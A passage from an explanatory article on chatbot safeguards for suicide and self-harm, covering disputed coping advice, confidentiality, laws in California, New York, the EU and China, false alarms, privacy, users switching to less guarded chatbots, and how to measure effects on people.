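Even what counts as good advice is disputed. When people in the primer's examples had urges to self-injure, ChatGPT and Gemini suggested physical sensations as a substitute. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which has some of the strongest evidence for reducing self-injury and suicide attempts, also teaches alternative ways of coping. But Anthropic considers it an improvement when Claude suggests such substitutes less often, because clinicians dispute them and research hasn't shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. The therapy teaches a set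 of skills, so its success doesn't show that any one substitute works.

Clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is at imminent risk, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that contacted the police or transferred a user directly to human support in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI cited users' privacy as its reason for not involving the police. Clinicians themselves are divided over involuntary rescue, partly because it can do harm.

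The primer prepared participants for a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. More than 50 people attended, including staff from AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Participants broadly agreed that AI companies should not be the only ones testing their systems, using rubrics the companies wrote themselves. They also discussed having a trusted third party store sensitive conversations so that researchers could study them.

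### Legal duties in a crisis conversation

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts, and companies must publish details of the protocol. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

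From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count won't show how many people called a crisis line or whether the call helped. The law doesn't require a chatbot to ask Daniel whether he is safe or to continue the conversation after giving him the phone number, so a company could comply by giving only the kind of bare referral that clinicians criticise.

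New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when they detect either. Operators must also regularly remind all users, adults as well as minors, that the companion isn't human.

Congress does not appear to have passed an equivalent federal duty. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it does not specify how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal user. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring a human to take over when a user expresses an intention to die by suicide, and requiring the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

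### False alarms, privacy and less guarded products

In the earlier example of a fairly accurate detector, about seven in eight flags were wrong. A company that sent parents an alert for every flag would frighten many families, and might reveal private conversations to a parent who is contributing to the child's distress.

Safeguards that connect warning signs across conversations have to store sensitive information. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" for this purpose in May 2026. In more than 4,000 evaluations by the company, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as at risk in later conversations. OpenAI found that the summaries had no meaningful effect on users' preferences in ordinary chats.

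Saltz and Leibowicz write that chatbots lack privacy protections equivalent to those in American health care. If users fear that someone will read or share their messages, they may disclose less, and safeguards would then have less to detect.

Users may also move to a product with weaker safeguards. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues switched to another chatbot after a refusal, and Emma used AI Mode on a school laptop that blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app. These cases show that people can get around a safeguard, but not how often they do.

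A safeguard could increase the total number of bad conversations if even a small share of users leave for a less safe chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people at risk each have one conversation with a chatbot that responds badly 10% of the time, which makes 100 bad conversations. A new safeguard halves the rate to 5% but annoys some users, who move to a companion app that responds badly 85% of the time. If 30 people leave, the total falls to about 74. If more than 62 leave, it rises above 100, even though the company would still measure a halved rate on its own chatbot.

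### Measuring effects on people

Companies often release features in stages, so they can measure the effects on users. For example, a company could offer a trusted-contact feature to a random half of consenting adults several months before the rest. Researchers could ask people in both groups, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, about suicidal thoughts, attempts and whom they had told. That would show whether the feature helped people or only led them to leave the chatbot.

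Such a trial would need several thousand people to detect a modest fall in suicidal thoughts, but ChatGPT has more than enough users at risk. The harder tasks would be getting informed consent, keeping in touch with people who leave, and arranging help for anyone who reports being in danger. Clicks on a helpline link would be much easier to count, but a person can click without calling, or call and feel no better.
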